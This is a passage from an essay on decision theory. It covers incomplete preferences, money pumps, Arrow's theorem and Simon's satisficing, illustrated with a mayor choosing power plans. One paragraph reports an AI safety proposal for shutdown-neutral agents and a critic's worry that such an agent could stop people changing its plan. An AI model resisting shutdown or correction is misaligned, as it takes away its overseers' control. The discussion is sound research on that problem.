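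The drawback is that later functions in the list matter only when the earlier ones tie exactly, and finer measurement makes ties rarer. A mayor who measures air to a hundredth of a point will give up eight points of supply to gain that hundredth. The rule is easier to defend if the first criterion is coarse, such as whether a plan is legal, because many plans then tie and the next criterion can affect the choice.

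### Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

A mayor who compares options by dominance alone violates completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a standard example of incompleteness, a choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. It seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as good as the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought a theory without completeness was possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it.

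In 1962, Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function that matches an agent's ranking of every pair of lotteries the agent can compare. If the agent prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, the function must give $p$ the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the two expected utilities must be equal. If the agent does not rank the two, the function can rank them in any way, so nobody can tell from the function which pairs the agent left unranked.

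Maximizing such a function can also rule out options that the agent has no reason to reject. Suppose the mayor prefers one gamble to another if its expected scores are at least as high on both criteria and higher on one. A coin toss between wind and coal averages 5.5 on each criterion, so she prefers it to the mixed plan. Any function of Aumann's kind must then rank wind or coal above the mixed plan, as every weighted sum does. If she has to pick a single plan rather than a gamble, she prefers none of the other three to the mixed plan, yet maximizing such a function would never select it.

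Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid both losses by using a set of utility functions. A 2002 draft with the same title and abstract, which carries the placeholder name Manolo Sr., sets out the theorem and its proof. The agent's preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. With finitely many outcomes, and more generally for any compact set of outcomes, this is the case if and only if there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

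$$p \succsim q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The agent strictly prefers lottery $p$ to another lottery if no function in the set gives $p$ a lower expected value and at least one gives it a higher expected value. If one function gives $p$ a higher expected value and another gives it a lower one, the agent has no preference between the lotteries. The set is unique up to changes that add no information, such as rescaling a function or adding the sum of two functions already in it. If preferences are complete, one function is enough and the theorem becomes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. One motive for the work was coalitional bargaining, where a coalition can have a separate utility function for each member.

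The set of utility functions can be much more informative than dominance. Suppose an analyst asks the mayor for her scaling constant, and she can only say that it lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Each value of $k$ in this range gives a utility function $ka + ks + (1 - 2k)as$, and she prefers one plan to another if all these functions give it higher utility. Each plan's utility is linear in $k$, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range.

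| Plan | Utility if $k = 0.2$ | Utility if $k = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.328 | 0.402 |
| Coal | 0.328 | 0.402 |
| Mixed | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Small mixed | 0.256 | 0.304 |

The mayor is indifferent between wind and coal, and she prefers wind, coal and the mixed plan to the small mixed plan. She cannot rank the mixed plan against wind or coal. This leaves two of the six pairs unranked, compared with five under dominance.

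Unranked outcomes also raise a question about gambles. Suppose a mayor who ranks outcomes only by dominance can sign one of two contracts that depend on the same coin toss. The first gives her wind on heads and the mixed plan on tails. The second gives her the mixed plan on heads and wind on tails, with an extra point of supply in both cases. On heads she compares (9, 2) with (5, 6), and on tails (5, 5) with (9, 3). Neither pair is ranked, so however the coin lands, she will not prefer the second contract's outcome.

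Statewise Maximality therefore permits her to sign either contract. A rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires her to prefer the second, because it offers the same chances of better versions of the same plans. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for this requirement. The multi-utility theorem also supports preferring the second contract, because it has the same expected air score and a higher expected supply score. Anyone who allows the first contract must give up independence as well as completeness.

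### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

Some agents need a complete ranking of their options but know only how the options rank on each criterion. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining voters' rankings into one ranking for society also applies to these agents, because its proof does not depend on the voters being people.

Suppose the mayor has three new plans and scores each on air, supply and low cost.

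| Plan | Clean air | Power supply | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Hydro | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gas | 2 | 7 | 8 |

She decides to prefer whichever of two plans does better on more criteria. Solar beats hydro on air and cost, hydro beats gas on air and supply, and gas beats solar on supply and cost. Her preferences form a cycle, so no plan is best.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority rule. Take any rule that turns the rankings by separate criteria into an overall ranking, and suppose that it meets three conditions:

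- The overall ranking is complete and transitive, however the separate criteria rank the options.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, one criterion must be a dictator. Whenever it ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does the same, even if all the other criteria rank them the opposite way.

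The three plans show the main step of the proof. A group of criteria is decisive if the overall ranking follows it whenever its members agree. If air and supply together are decisive, the overall ranking puts hydro above gas, because both criteria do. If it also puts solar above gas, air prevails against the other two criteria. Otherwise gas is at least as good as solar, so hydro ranks above solar and supply prevails against the other two. Further steps show that a criterion that prevails alone on one pair prevails on every pair. All the criteria together are decisive by the second condition, and repeating the argument reduces any decisive group to one criterion.

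A lexicographic rule meets all three conditions, with its first criterion as the dictator. An agent that wants to avoid a dictator can use the sizes of the scores, but this breaks the third condition. If the mayor adds up the scores, solar gets 17, hydro 18 and gas 17. Hydro now beats solar because its five-point lead on supply outweighs solar's leads of one point on air and three on cost.

This only works if the scores are comparable across criteria. If cost counted double, gas would win with 25 points, against 22 for solar and 20 for hydro. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even when differences within each scale are meaningful, one criterion is again a dictator if the ranking must stay the same whenever someone rescales a single criterion.

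For this reason, the theorem constrains a single agent less than an electorate. People dispute whether anyone can measure one voter's gain against another's loss, but the mayor only has to compare her own criteria, which she does by answering Keeney's questions. The theorem matters if she can't or won't answer them, but even then she can avoid a dictator by dropping completeness. Pareto dominance meets all the other conditions and gives every criterion a veto.

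### A money pump for the mayor

One way to test whether such preferences are irrational is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends this test and requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone better informed without being irrational.

The mayor who goes by the majority of criteria is easy to exploit. Suppose she holds the solar plan and a dealer makes her up to three offers. First, she can pay a small fee to keep solar for good. If she declines, she can take hydro. If she declines that too, she can take gas or keep solar without a fee. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take gas, because she prefers it to solar. At the second she would therefore be choosing between hydro and gas, and would take hydro. So the first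 offer is a choice between solar with a small fee and hydro, and she pays the fee, even though she could have kept solar for free by declining every offer.

A mayor who compares plans by dominance has no such cycle, but she can still end up worse off. Suppose she holds the mixed plan and a dealer offers to swap it for wind. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. If he then offers the small mixed plan in exchange for wind, she again has no preference and may accept. She would then hold a plan that is worse on both criteria than the one she started with.

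The mayor would have refused the second swap if she had considered wind exactly as good as the mixed plan, because she would then have preferred wind to anything worse than the mixed plan. Gustafsson calls an absence of ranking between two options a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap need not close when one option gets slightly better or worse. The mayor whose constant lies between 0.2 and 0.3 also has a gap between wind and the mixed plan, but it is narrower. She prefers wind to the small mixed plan, and in two swaps that begin and end with a mixed plan she can lose only about 0.2 points on each criterion.

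Gustafsson doesn't rely on these two swaps, because the mayor's preferences don't require her to accept either one. The dealer might end up only trading wind for the mixed plan. Gustafsson also thinks a rational agent would refuse the first swap, since it can't lead to anything she prefers to the mixed plan and might lead to something worse. He then uses this caution to build a pump in which the agent's own reasoning requires her to take a loss. In the mayor's case, the pump needs two extra plans, a trimmed mixed plan that scores 4.5 on both criteria and a weakened wind plan that scores 8 on air and 2 on supply. She starts with the mixed plan.

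| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trimmed mixed (4.5, 4.5) | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Small mixed (4, 4) | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Wind (9, 2) | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Weakened wind (8, 2) | Keeps mixed (5, 5) |

At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or decline. If she declines offer 3, she risks ending up with weakened wind and can't get anything she prefers to wind, so, being cautious, she accepts wind there. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the small mixed plan and wind, and again she might choose either. If she declines offer 1, she risks the small mixed plan and can't get anything she prefers to the trimmed one. She therefore accepts offer 1 and ends up with the trimmed mixed plan, although she would have kept the full one by declining four times.

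Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions that may be false. An important one here is decision-tree separability, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At offer 4, for example, the fact that the mayor has just turned down a better wind plan cannot count against the weakened one. Gustafsson treats such missed options as sunk costs.

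He has similar arguments for transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, so the argument against the lexicographic mayor is weaker than the one against the mayor with gaps. He also denies that completeness is too demanding for a limited mind. The 121 possible score lists form 7,260 pairs, but an agent only needs a procedure for ranking a pair when it comes up, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

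### Choosing with past options in mind

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a choice rule under which preference gaps do no harm. Among the plans that are still acceptable, the agent discards any that is worse than another such plan that was available earlier. Suppose the mayor has swapped the mixed plan for wind. When the dealer offers the small mixed plan, she refuses because she could have had the full one. In the four-offer pump, the same rule makes her reject weakened wind at offer 4, because she could have had wind. She would keep the mixed plan at offer 4, so she has no reason for caution at offer 3. She rejects the small mixed plan at offer 2, so she has no reason to accept the trimmed one at offer 1.

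The rule refines one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule eliminates any option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen proves that an agent that follows his version never carries out a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have carried out. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A version for agents that reason backwards from their later choices also covers uncertain outcomes.

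Petersen's rule conflicts with separability, because unavailable options affect what the mayor does. But the usual objection to honouring sunk costs is weak here. Honouring them is a mistake when it makes people choose something they now like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The mayor doesn't prefer the small mixed plan to wind, so she gives up nothing by her current preferences when she keeps wind. She uses her memory only to settle a choice that her preferences left open. That memory must be reliable, because she can still lose if she forgets that she once held the mixed plan.

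In the discussion below Petersen's article, a critic objects that such an agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. It picks one of the acceptable plans at the start, then acts like an agent that ranks everything in line with that plan. For example, once the mayor has exchanged the mixed plan for wind, she refuses the small mixed plan, just as someone who preferred wind to it would.

Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. The mayor, offered the small mixed plan, the mixed plan or wind, may take wind today and the mixed plan tomorrow, so taking wind today doesn't show that she prefers it. She isn't indifferent either, because wind can't be exactly as good as both mixed plans when one is better than the other. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can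 predict where it will go, but that doesn't mean it had a preference before it set off.

Repeated choices may still close some gaps, especially when options appear that the agent did not foresee, but Petersen shows that there is a limit on how many gaps can close. He sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, its choice stays open between at least as many options as there are classes. The four plans form three classes: wind, coal, and the two mixed plans together. The mayor may come to act as if she ranked the small mixed plan below the rest, but her choice among wind, coal and the other mixed plan can stay open indefinitely.

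The disagreement has a practical side in AI safety, where Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. The critic fears that such an agent would settle on a plan at the start and then stop people from changing it. Petersen answers that the gap matters when the agent considers interfering, and that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for what the agent does afterwards. Both positions are consistent with Petersen's theorems. The critic is concerned with what the agent does once it has chosen a plan, and the theorems leave open which plans it might choose.

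### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, suggested in 2019 that an agent with a gap may refuse to trade. He described such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The mayor's committee has one member for air and one for supply. The supply member blocks a swap from the mixed plan to wind, and the air member blocks the swap back. She therefore keeps whichever plan she has, and the two-swap pump never starts. The committee is close to the set of utility functions in the multi-utility theorem, but the veto adds a bias towards the status quo. The committee also gives no guidance if the mayor has no plan yet and must pick one.

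*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members would do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is John's least favorite topping and David's favorite. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which leaves both better off.

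The mayor's committee can do the same by following the two-swap pump in reverse. Suppose the committee will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, it holds the small mixed plan and can swap it for wind. In the second, it holds wind and can swap it for the mixed plan. It can choose one of four policies in advance.

| Small mixed for wind? | Wind for mixed? | Average air | Average supply | Ranking that fits |
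|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 6.5 | 3 | None |
| Accept | Accept | 7 | 3.5 | Mixed, wind, small mixed |
| Accept | Refuse | 9 | 2 | Wind, mixed, small mixed |
| Refuse | Accept | 4.5 | 4.5 | Mixed, small mixed, wind |

The vetoes lead to the first policy, which is worse for both members than accepting both swaps. But if the second situation is three times as likely as the first, accepting both swaps lowers average air from 7.75 to 6, and the air member would object. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising. If the committee always accepts wind but accepts the mixed plan only one time in three, it ends up with wind as often as under the vetoes, and with the mixed plan as often as it previously got the small one. Average air rises from 7.75 to 8 and average supply from 2.5 to 2.75.

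They conclude that an agent has a reason to complete its preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If there is no such trio, a utility function can represent the preferences by treating options the agent can't rank against each other as ties. They present the argument as a sketch rather than a full proof. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, can make binding agreements and can randomise. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade, although a trader with foresight might accept a worse pizza to exchange it later for a better one.

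Each side seems to be right about something. Only one of the four policies is worse than another for both members, and it is also the only one that fits no complete ranking, which supports Wentworth and Lorell. But the other three each fit a different ranking, and neither member's utility function rules any of them out. An agent that follows Petersen's rule and compares whole policies in advance would also avoid that one policy, and could adopt any of the other three. The loss comes from deciding each swap separately by veto, and an agent can avoid it without starting with a complete ranking. Choosing among the three remaining policies is a bargaining problem, because the air member does best if the committee always ends up with wind and the supply member does best if it never does. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members can reach an agreement.

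## The argument that limited computation favours simple criteria

The theorems about utility functions and incomplete preferences leave out the calculation needed to choose. An agent that can rank any two options still has to find the best one, and that can take more calculation than the agent can do. Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations therefore look for options that are good enough. His argument works best when many options are good enough. If an agent sets demanding thresholds on several criteria, finding an option that meets them all can be as hard as finding the best one. The agent may then save more work by using fewer criteria.

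### What full optimisation demands

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbooks with an agent that knows and calculates only as much as real organisms can. He treated these limits as part of the agent's situation, since an animal's capacity to calculate restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does.

In his model, an agent chooses from a set of actions $A$, though it may consider only some of them. Each action $a$ can lead to any outcome in a set $S_a$, and each outcome $s$ has a payoff $V(s)$. An agent that knows which outcome each action will lead to can choose the action with the highest payoff. If it knows only the probabilities of the outcomes, it can choose the action with the highest expected payoff. If it knows only which outcomes are possible, it can choose the action whose worst payoff is highest.

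All of these rules require the agent to foresee every possible outcome, give each one a payoff and be able to compare any two of them. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do make such calculations in complex choices. He based his own simpler rules on everyday observation and did not try to show how often people use them. The article therefore explains how a limited agent could choose but gives little evidence about how people actually choose.

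### Satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes

Simon's basic simplification gives an outcome a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The agent picks out a set $S'$ of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an action $a$ whose possible outcomes $S_a$ are all in that set ($S_a \subseteq S'$). It needs detailed information only about actions that look likely to meet this condition, and it can stop as soon as it finds one that does.

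Taken literally, this rule requires the agent to reject any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of an unsatisfactory outcome. Simon's 1953 draft, also called *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, included a more tolerant version, in which the agent accepts an action if the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome is small enough. To use that version, the agent must know some probabilities.

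Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. He also argued that a two-valued payoff, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, can approximate a utility function that rises steeply and then flattens out, as it might for a seller who needs $15,000 to clear a debt.

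These answers give the threshold different roles. A seller who faces one offer at a time can prefer every extra dollar and use the threshold only to decide when to stop. For the seller with the debt, the threshold describes what she wants. Seeing someone accept the first satisfactory offer therefore doesn't show that the person has a pass-or-fail goal.

### The chess estimate

Simon thought that chess players use a similar rule in the middle and end game. White looks for a move that could lead to a clearly won position, then checks Black's possible replies. If Black can escape, White tries another move. Simon tested the rule on two middle-game positions. He estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, which works out to roughly 32 choices per move. The rule left fewer than 100 variations to examine in each position.

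This is weak evidence. Simon analysed only two positions, did the analysis himself and published neither the positions nor the moves. In the draft, he calls the positions "combinations", a chess term for sequences of forcing moves such as checks and captures. Such moves leave the opponent few replies, so these positions were unusually easy to search. The estimate also doesn't separate the work he saved by stopping at a win from the work he saved by judging which moves were worth examining.

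Chess also suits a simple payoff better than most choices, because the result is a win, a draw or a loss. A player loses nothing by ignoring differences between two certain wins, whereas a mayor who treats all acceptable power plans alike may give up cleaner air. Even in chess, programs that give positions finely graded scores later beat the best human players. Limited computation prevents a player from examining every line of play, but it doesn't force the player to score positions with only two or three values.

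### A separate aspiration level for each criterion

Simon's article also deals with choice by several criteria, though this part often gets less attention. He wrote that standard theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", and he replaced the single payoff with a vector payoff, $V(s) = (V_1(s), \dots, V_n(s))$. Simon said the components could be the payoffs of different members of a group, the payoffs of one action under different possible consequences, or one person's values when these have no common denominator, as when someone compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige.

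The agent sets an aspiration level $k_i$ for each component and accepts an outcome if

$$V_i(s) \geq k_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

An agent that sets separate aspiration levels for salary and climate never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, and a very high salary can't make up for a climate below its aspiration level. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit this idea with inspiring later models that treat one decision maker as several selves with different criteria.

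If the mayor sets both aspiration levels at 4, wind (9, 2) and coal (2, 9) fail, while the mixed plan (5, 5) and the small mixed plan (4, 4) pass. If she looks at the plans one at a time and takes the first that passes, she will choose the small mixed plan whenever she sees it before the mixed plan, even though it is worse on both criteria. In a random order, this happens half the time.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what she knew. If engineers bring her one design a month, she may have good reason to accept the small mixed plan before anyone has designed the larger one. If she already has all four plans, comparing the two that passed takes almost no effort. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe a rule by Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson for such a comparison. The agent first keeps the satisfactory options and, if several remain, picks the best by a further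 criterion. A mayor who used supply as that criterion would choose the larger mixed plan.

### How aspiration levels rise and fall

Nothing so far guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon therefore let aspiration levels rise when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it does not. Falling levels eventually make some option satisfactory, and rising levels tend to leave only a few. He called this a "vague principle" and didn't specify how fast the levels change or which level changes first.

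With two criteria, the outcome depends on these details. Suppose the mayor starts with both levels at 6, which no plan meets. If she lowers both to 5, she accepts the mixed plan. If she keeps air at 6 and lowers only supply, she accepts wind once the supply level reaches 2. If she keeps supply at 6 and lowers only air, she accepts coal. She never states a tradeoff between air and supply, but the way she lowers the levels has the same effect as stating one.

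The agent can also respond to failure by looking for more options. Simon called an agent more persistent if it relies more on widening its search and less on lowering its standards. He gave students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They disliked the options that could lead to either large profits or ruin, and tried to invent safer ones. The trial was informal, but it suggests that people look for new options when they dislike the ones they have, a response that models with a fixed list of options leave out.

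Artinger and Gigerenzer found a simple form of adjustment among used-car dealers who advertise online. Artinger and colleagues report that nearly all of these dealers start with a high price, keep it for a fixed time and then lower it, usually by a set amount, repeating this until the car sells. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership can therefore have different prices, because one may have been on sale for longer. The dealers cut prices sooner in areas with more people and more competitors. But they adjust only the price, so their behaviour doesn't show how people choose which of several standards to relax.

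The economist Reinhard Selten worked with Heinz Sauermann on a theory that does cover this choice. Selten (2011) explains in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* that the agent has several goal variables, such as profit and market share, which it doesn't trade off against one another. It sets a level for each variable and ranks the variables by urgency. If the current levels are feasible, it tries to raise the most urgent one by a step. If it can't, it tries the next most urgent. When it can't raise any of them, it stops and carries out the plan. If the starting levels are not feasible, it lowers one of them step by step until they are.

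Suppose the mayor starts with both levels at 4 and treats supply as more urgent. She can raise supply to 5, because the mixed plan still passes, but not to 6. She then raises air to 5. No further step is possible, so she chooses the mixed plan. If her steps are as fine as the scores, this method never selects a dominated plan, because a plan that dominated it would have let her raise at least one level again. Her choice still depends on the starting levels. If she starts with air at 2 and supply at 5, she raises supply to 9 and chooses coal.

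Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with participants who managed a simulated monopoly or a simulated financial institution. Participants chose their own goal variables, and by the end of a period they had more than one goal variable in 92 per cent of cases in the monopoly and 91 per cent in the financial institution. They usually changed the target level for exactly one variable at a time, as the theory predicts. But the software told them whether their target levels were feasible and whether they could improve them. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of how people adjust several target levels, but they don't show that people could do the calculations behind it.

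### Goal programming

Goal programming turns aspiration levels into a calculation. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper helped develop it, and Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa (2020), in *Shared value economics*, present it as a way to put Simon's idea into practice. For each criterion $j$, let $x_j$ be the score and $b_j$ the target. The amount by which the score exceeds the target is $\delta_j^+$, and the amount by which it falls short is $\delta_j^-$. The agent then chooses the option that solves

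$$\min \sum_{j=1}^n \frac{w_j(\delta_j^+ + \delta_j^-)}{b_j} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_j = b_j + \delta_j^+ - \delta_j^-,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on criterion $j$ and the weights add up to 1. Dividing by $b_j$ measures each deviation as a fraction of its target. Salas-Molina and colleagues apply the formula to a group, with one target per member and weights that stand for bargaining power, but it works in the same way for one agent's criteria.

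The formula penalises exceeding a target, which makes sense for the dose of a drug but not for clean air. An agent that only minds falling short can leave out $\delta_j^+$. The table gives the mayor's totals with equal weights, and lower totals are better.

| Plan | Targets of 4, all deviations | Targets of 6, shortfalls only | Targets of 10, shortfalls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0.45 |
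| Coal | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0.45 |
| Mixed | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Small mixed | 0 | 0.333 | 0.60 |

With targets of 4, the formula selects the small mixed plan because it matches both targets exactly, although the larger mixed plan dominates it. With targets of 6, no plan passes, but the formula still selects the mixed plan. With targets of 10, no plan can exceed a target, so the formula ranks plans in the same order as the sum of their scores, and wind and coal come first.

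Goal programming uses Simon's aspiration levels but not the rest of his argument. It searches for a minimum, so it is a form of optimisation, and it needs weights, which he thought agents usually lack. However, it can rank options that fail, while a single pass-or-fail goal leaves them tied.

### How much work thresholds save

Simon's computational argument relied on a distinction from linear programming, a method for planning under limits expressed as linear inequalities. In his example, a plan to mobilise an economy must not require more workers or steel than the economy has. A feasibility test checks whether a plan stays within the limits, while optimisation looks for the best plan that does. To satisfice, the planner adds another inequality requiring the payoff to reach some minimum. Once a plan meets all the inequalities, the planner need not check whether a better one exists.

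Looking for a plan that meets a threshold, rather than the best plan, saves less computation than it seems to if the threshold is high. Suppose the best available plan has a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A planner could find that score in at most four tests by asking whether any plan scores at least 5, then raising or lowering the threshold depending on the answer. With a million possible scores, about twenty tests are enough. So if these tests were always easy, optimisation would be nearly as easy.

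Accepting the first satisfactory option saves the most time when many options are satisfactory. If one design in twenty is satisfactory and the mayor looks at designs in random order, she will look at about twenty on average to find one, even if there are millions. If only one in 10,000 is satisfactory, she will look at about 10,000. An agent with limited time therefore has a reason to set modest thresholds.

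An agent that can't meet all its goals may also want to know which of them it can meet together. With $n$ goals, there are $2^n$ combinations to consider, which is 1,024 for ten goals and over a billion for thirty. Salas-Molina and colleagues describe the same growth for coalitions, where ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The number of combinations becomes a problem when someone has to design an option instead of choosing from a list. To test four plans against ten goals, the mayor needs at most forty checks.

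Choosing a route is a problem of this kind. Suppose a city builds a power line in $n$ stages. At stage $i$ it can run the line overland, which causes $2^{i-1}$ units of damage to the landscape, or put it in a tunnel, which adds $2^{i-1}$ units of cost. With three stages there are eight possible lines, with added costs from 0 to 7 units. Each line's added cost and damage sum to 7, so every cheaper line does more damage and no line dominates another. The same is true for any number of stages, so with thirty stages over a billion lines are undominated. No algorithm can list them all quickly, because just writing them down takes too long. This is a worst case, and many real networks have far fewer undominated routes.

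If the city cares about only one of the two criteria, the problem is trivial. To minimise cost, for example, it goes overland at every stage, which takes thirty simple decisions. A weighted sum is just as easy to minimise, but it is a crude guide here. Minimising it gives a line that is all tunnels or all overland, unless the weights are equal, in which case every line has the same score.

Aspiration levels on both criteria may not help at all. Suppose the amounts at the different stages can be any whole numbers, with total $T$, and the city wants both cost and damage to be at most $T/2$. Since cost and damage always add up to $T$, each must be exactly $T/2$. The city therefore has to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. Computer scientists call this the partition problem, and it is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method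 that finds one quickly in every large case. (There are quick methods when the numbers are small.)

The problem becomes easy again if the city relaxes its standards slightly. Let $m$ be the largest amount at any stage. At each stage, the city can add the new amount to whichever running total, cost or damage, is smaller. The two totals then never differ by more than $m$, so the finished line keeps both at or below $(T+m)/2$. Limited computation therefore gives an agent a reason to use either modest thresholds or fewer criteria.

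Selten argued more sweepingly that people cannot be the consistent decision makers that standard theory describes, because checking whether a body of preference or probability judgements is consistent is NP-complete. This conclusion is too strong. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and some kinds of inconsistency are easy to detect, such as a cycle in a list of pairwise preferences. An agent that calculates all its choices from one utility function also doesn't need to check them against each other. For example, the mayor who answered Keeney's questions will rank every plan consistently as long as she uses the resulting formula.

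In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled an early case of people using fewer criteria, which he found when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on the objectives, but they kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could work out what an extra dollar for either activity would achieve. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

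Simon explained that when people can't connect a broad goal to their actions, they judge decisions by narrower goals that they can observe being met. He also acknowledged that self-interest and the pursuit of power can influence which of these goals they adopt. The playground dispute therefore fits the computational argument, but it can't show that limited computation was the only cause.

### Whether satisficing is optimal search under another name

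Many economists accept that people stop at good enough options but deny that this departs from optimisation. If searching has a cost, an agent that maximises its payoff minus that cost will also stop before it has seen every option. George Stigler developed this idea in 1961 using the example of a used-car buyer who searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected benefit.

Simon had included a model of this kind in the appendix to his 1955 article. The house seller sets an acceptance price each day and knows the probabilities of future offers. The best acceptance price for today is the amount she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and sets the best prices from tomorrow on. Suppose she has three days and each day brings one offer of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, all equally likely. On the last day she takes anything, so she expects $15,000. Her acceptance price on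 the second day is therefore $15,000. From the second day on, she can then expect about $16,667, which is her acceptance price on the first day. Her acceptance price falls because she has fewer days left, even if the offers haven't disappointed her.

The economist Roy Radner, in *Satisficing* (1975), gave a standard case in which the threshold stays fixed. The agent draws values one after another from a known probability distribution, pays a constant cost $c$ for each draw and wants to maximise the largest value minus the total cost. The best rule is to stop at the first value of at least $z$, where $z$ is the level at which one more draw is just worth its cost:

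$$E[\max(X - z,\, 0)] = c.$$

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the left side equals $(10-z)^2/20$. At a cost of 0.2 per draw, the agent should stop at the first value of 8 or more, which takes five draws on average. At a cost of 1.8, it should stop at the first value of 4 or more.

So a mayor who accepts any plan worth at least 4 could be an optimiser for whom each further search takes a lot of effort. But an observer can explain almost any threshold this way by assuming a suitable amount of effort after seeing it. The explanation is informative about the mayor only if the observer measures her search effort separately.

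Radner noted that in some fairly simple problems, no aspiration level describes the best policy, even if the level can depend on earlier observations. Suppose a city is one of two kinds, and the mayor doesn't know which. In one kind, every possible plan is worth 5. In the other, each plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10. Each new plan costs 1 to draw up. If the first plan is worth 5, she should stop, because no other plan will be better. If it is worth 6, she should continue, because the next one has an even chance of adding 4. She should therefore accept a 5 and reject a 6, which no aspiration level allows. This happens because she can infer from a plan's value what other plans might be worth.

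Simon objected to the optimal-search view, arguing that agents usually lack the information it requires. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the offers she might receive. He thought a real seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts. He granted that if an agent could measure both its payoff and its search costs, one could combine them to calculate how persistently it should search. But he thought agents generally know neither these costs nor the weights for comparing several kinds of payoff.

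The missing weights are a harder problem than the missing costs, because an agent can't always find them by gathering information. Suppose the mayor, whose scaling constant lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, has the wind plan and could certainly get the mixed plan by searching for another month. She would gain 0.022 by the utility function at one end of her range and lose 0.002 by the one at the other end. If a month of search reduces utility by 0.01, she should continue according to the first function and stop according to the second, so she has no optimal stopping point even if she knows everything about the search.

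The two views may predict the same behaviour in the long run. Simon allowed that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might eventually lead to the same choices as optimal search. Artinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could learn from experience came close to an optimal stopping rule. This is most plausible when someone faces similar choices many times. A mayor who builds one power station has little chance to learn where to set her threshold.

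### Deciding how much to decide

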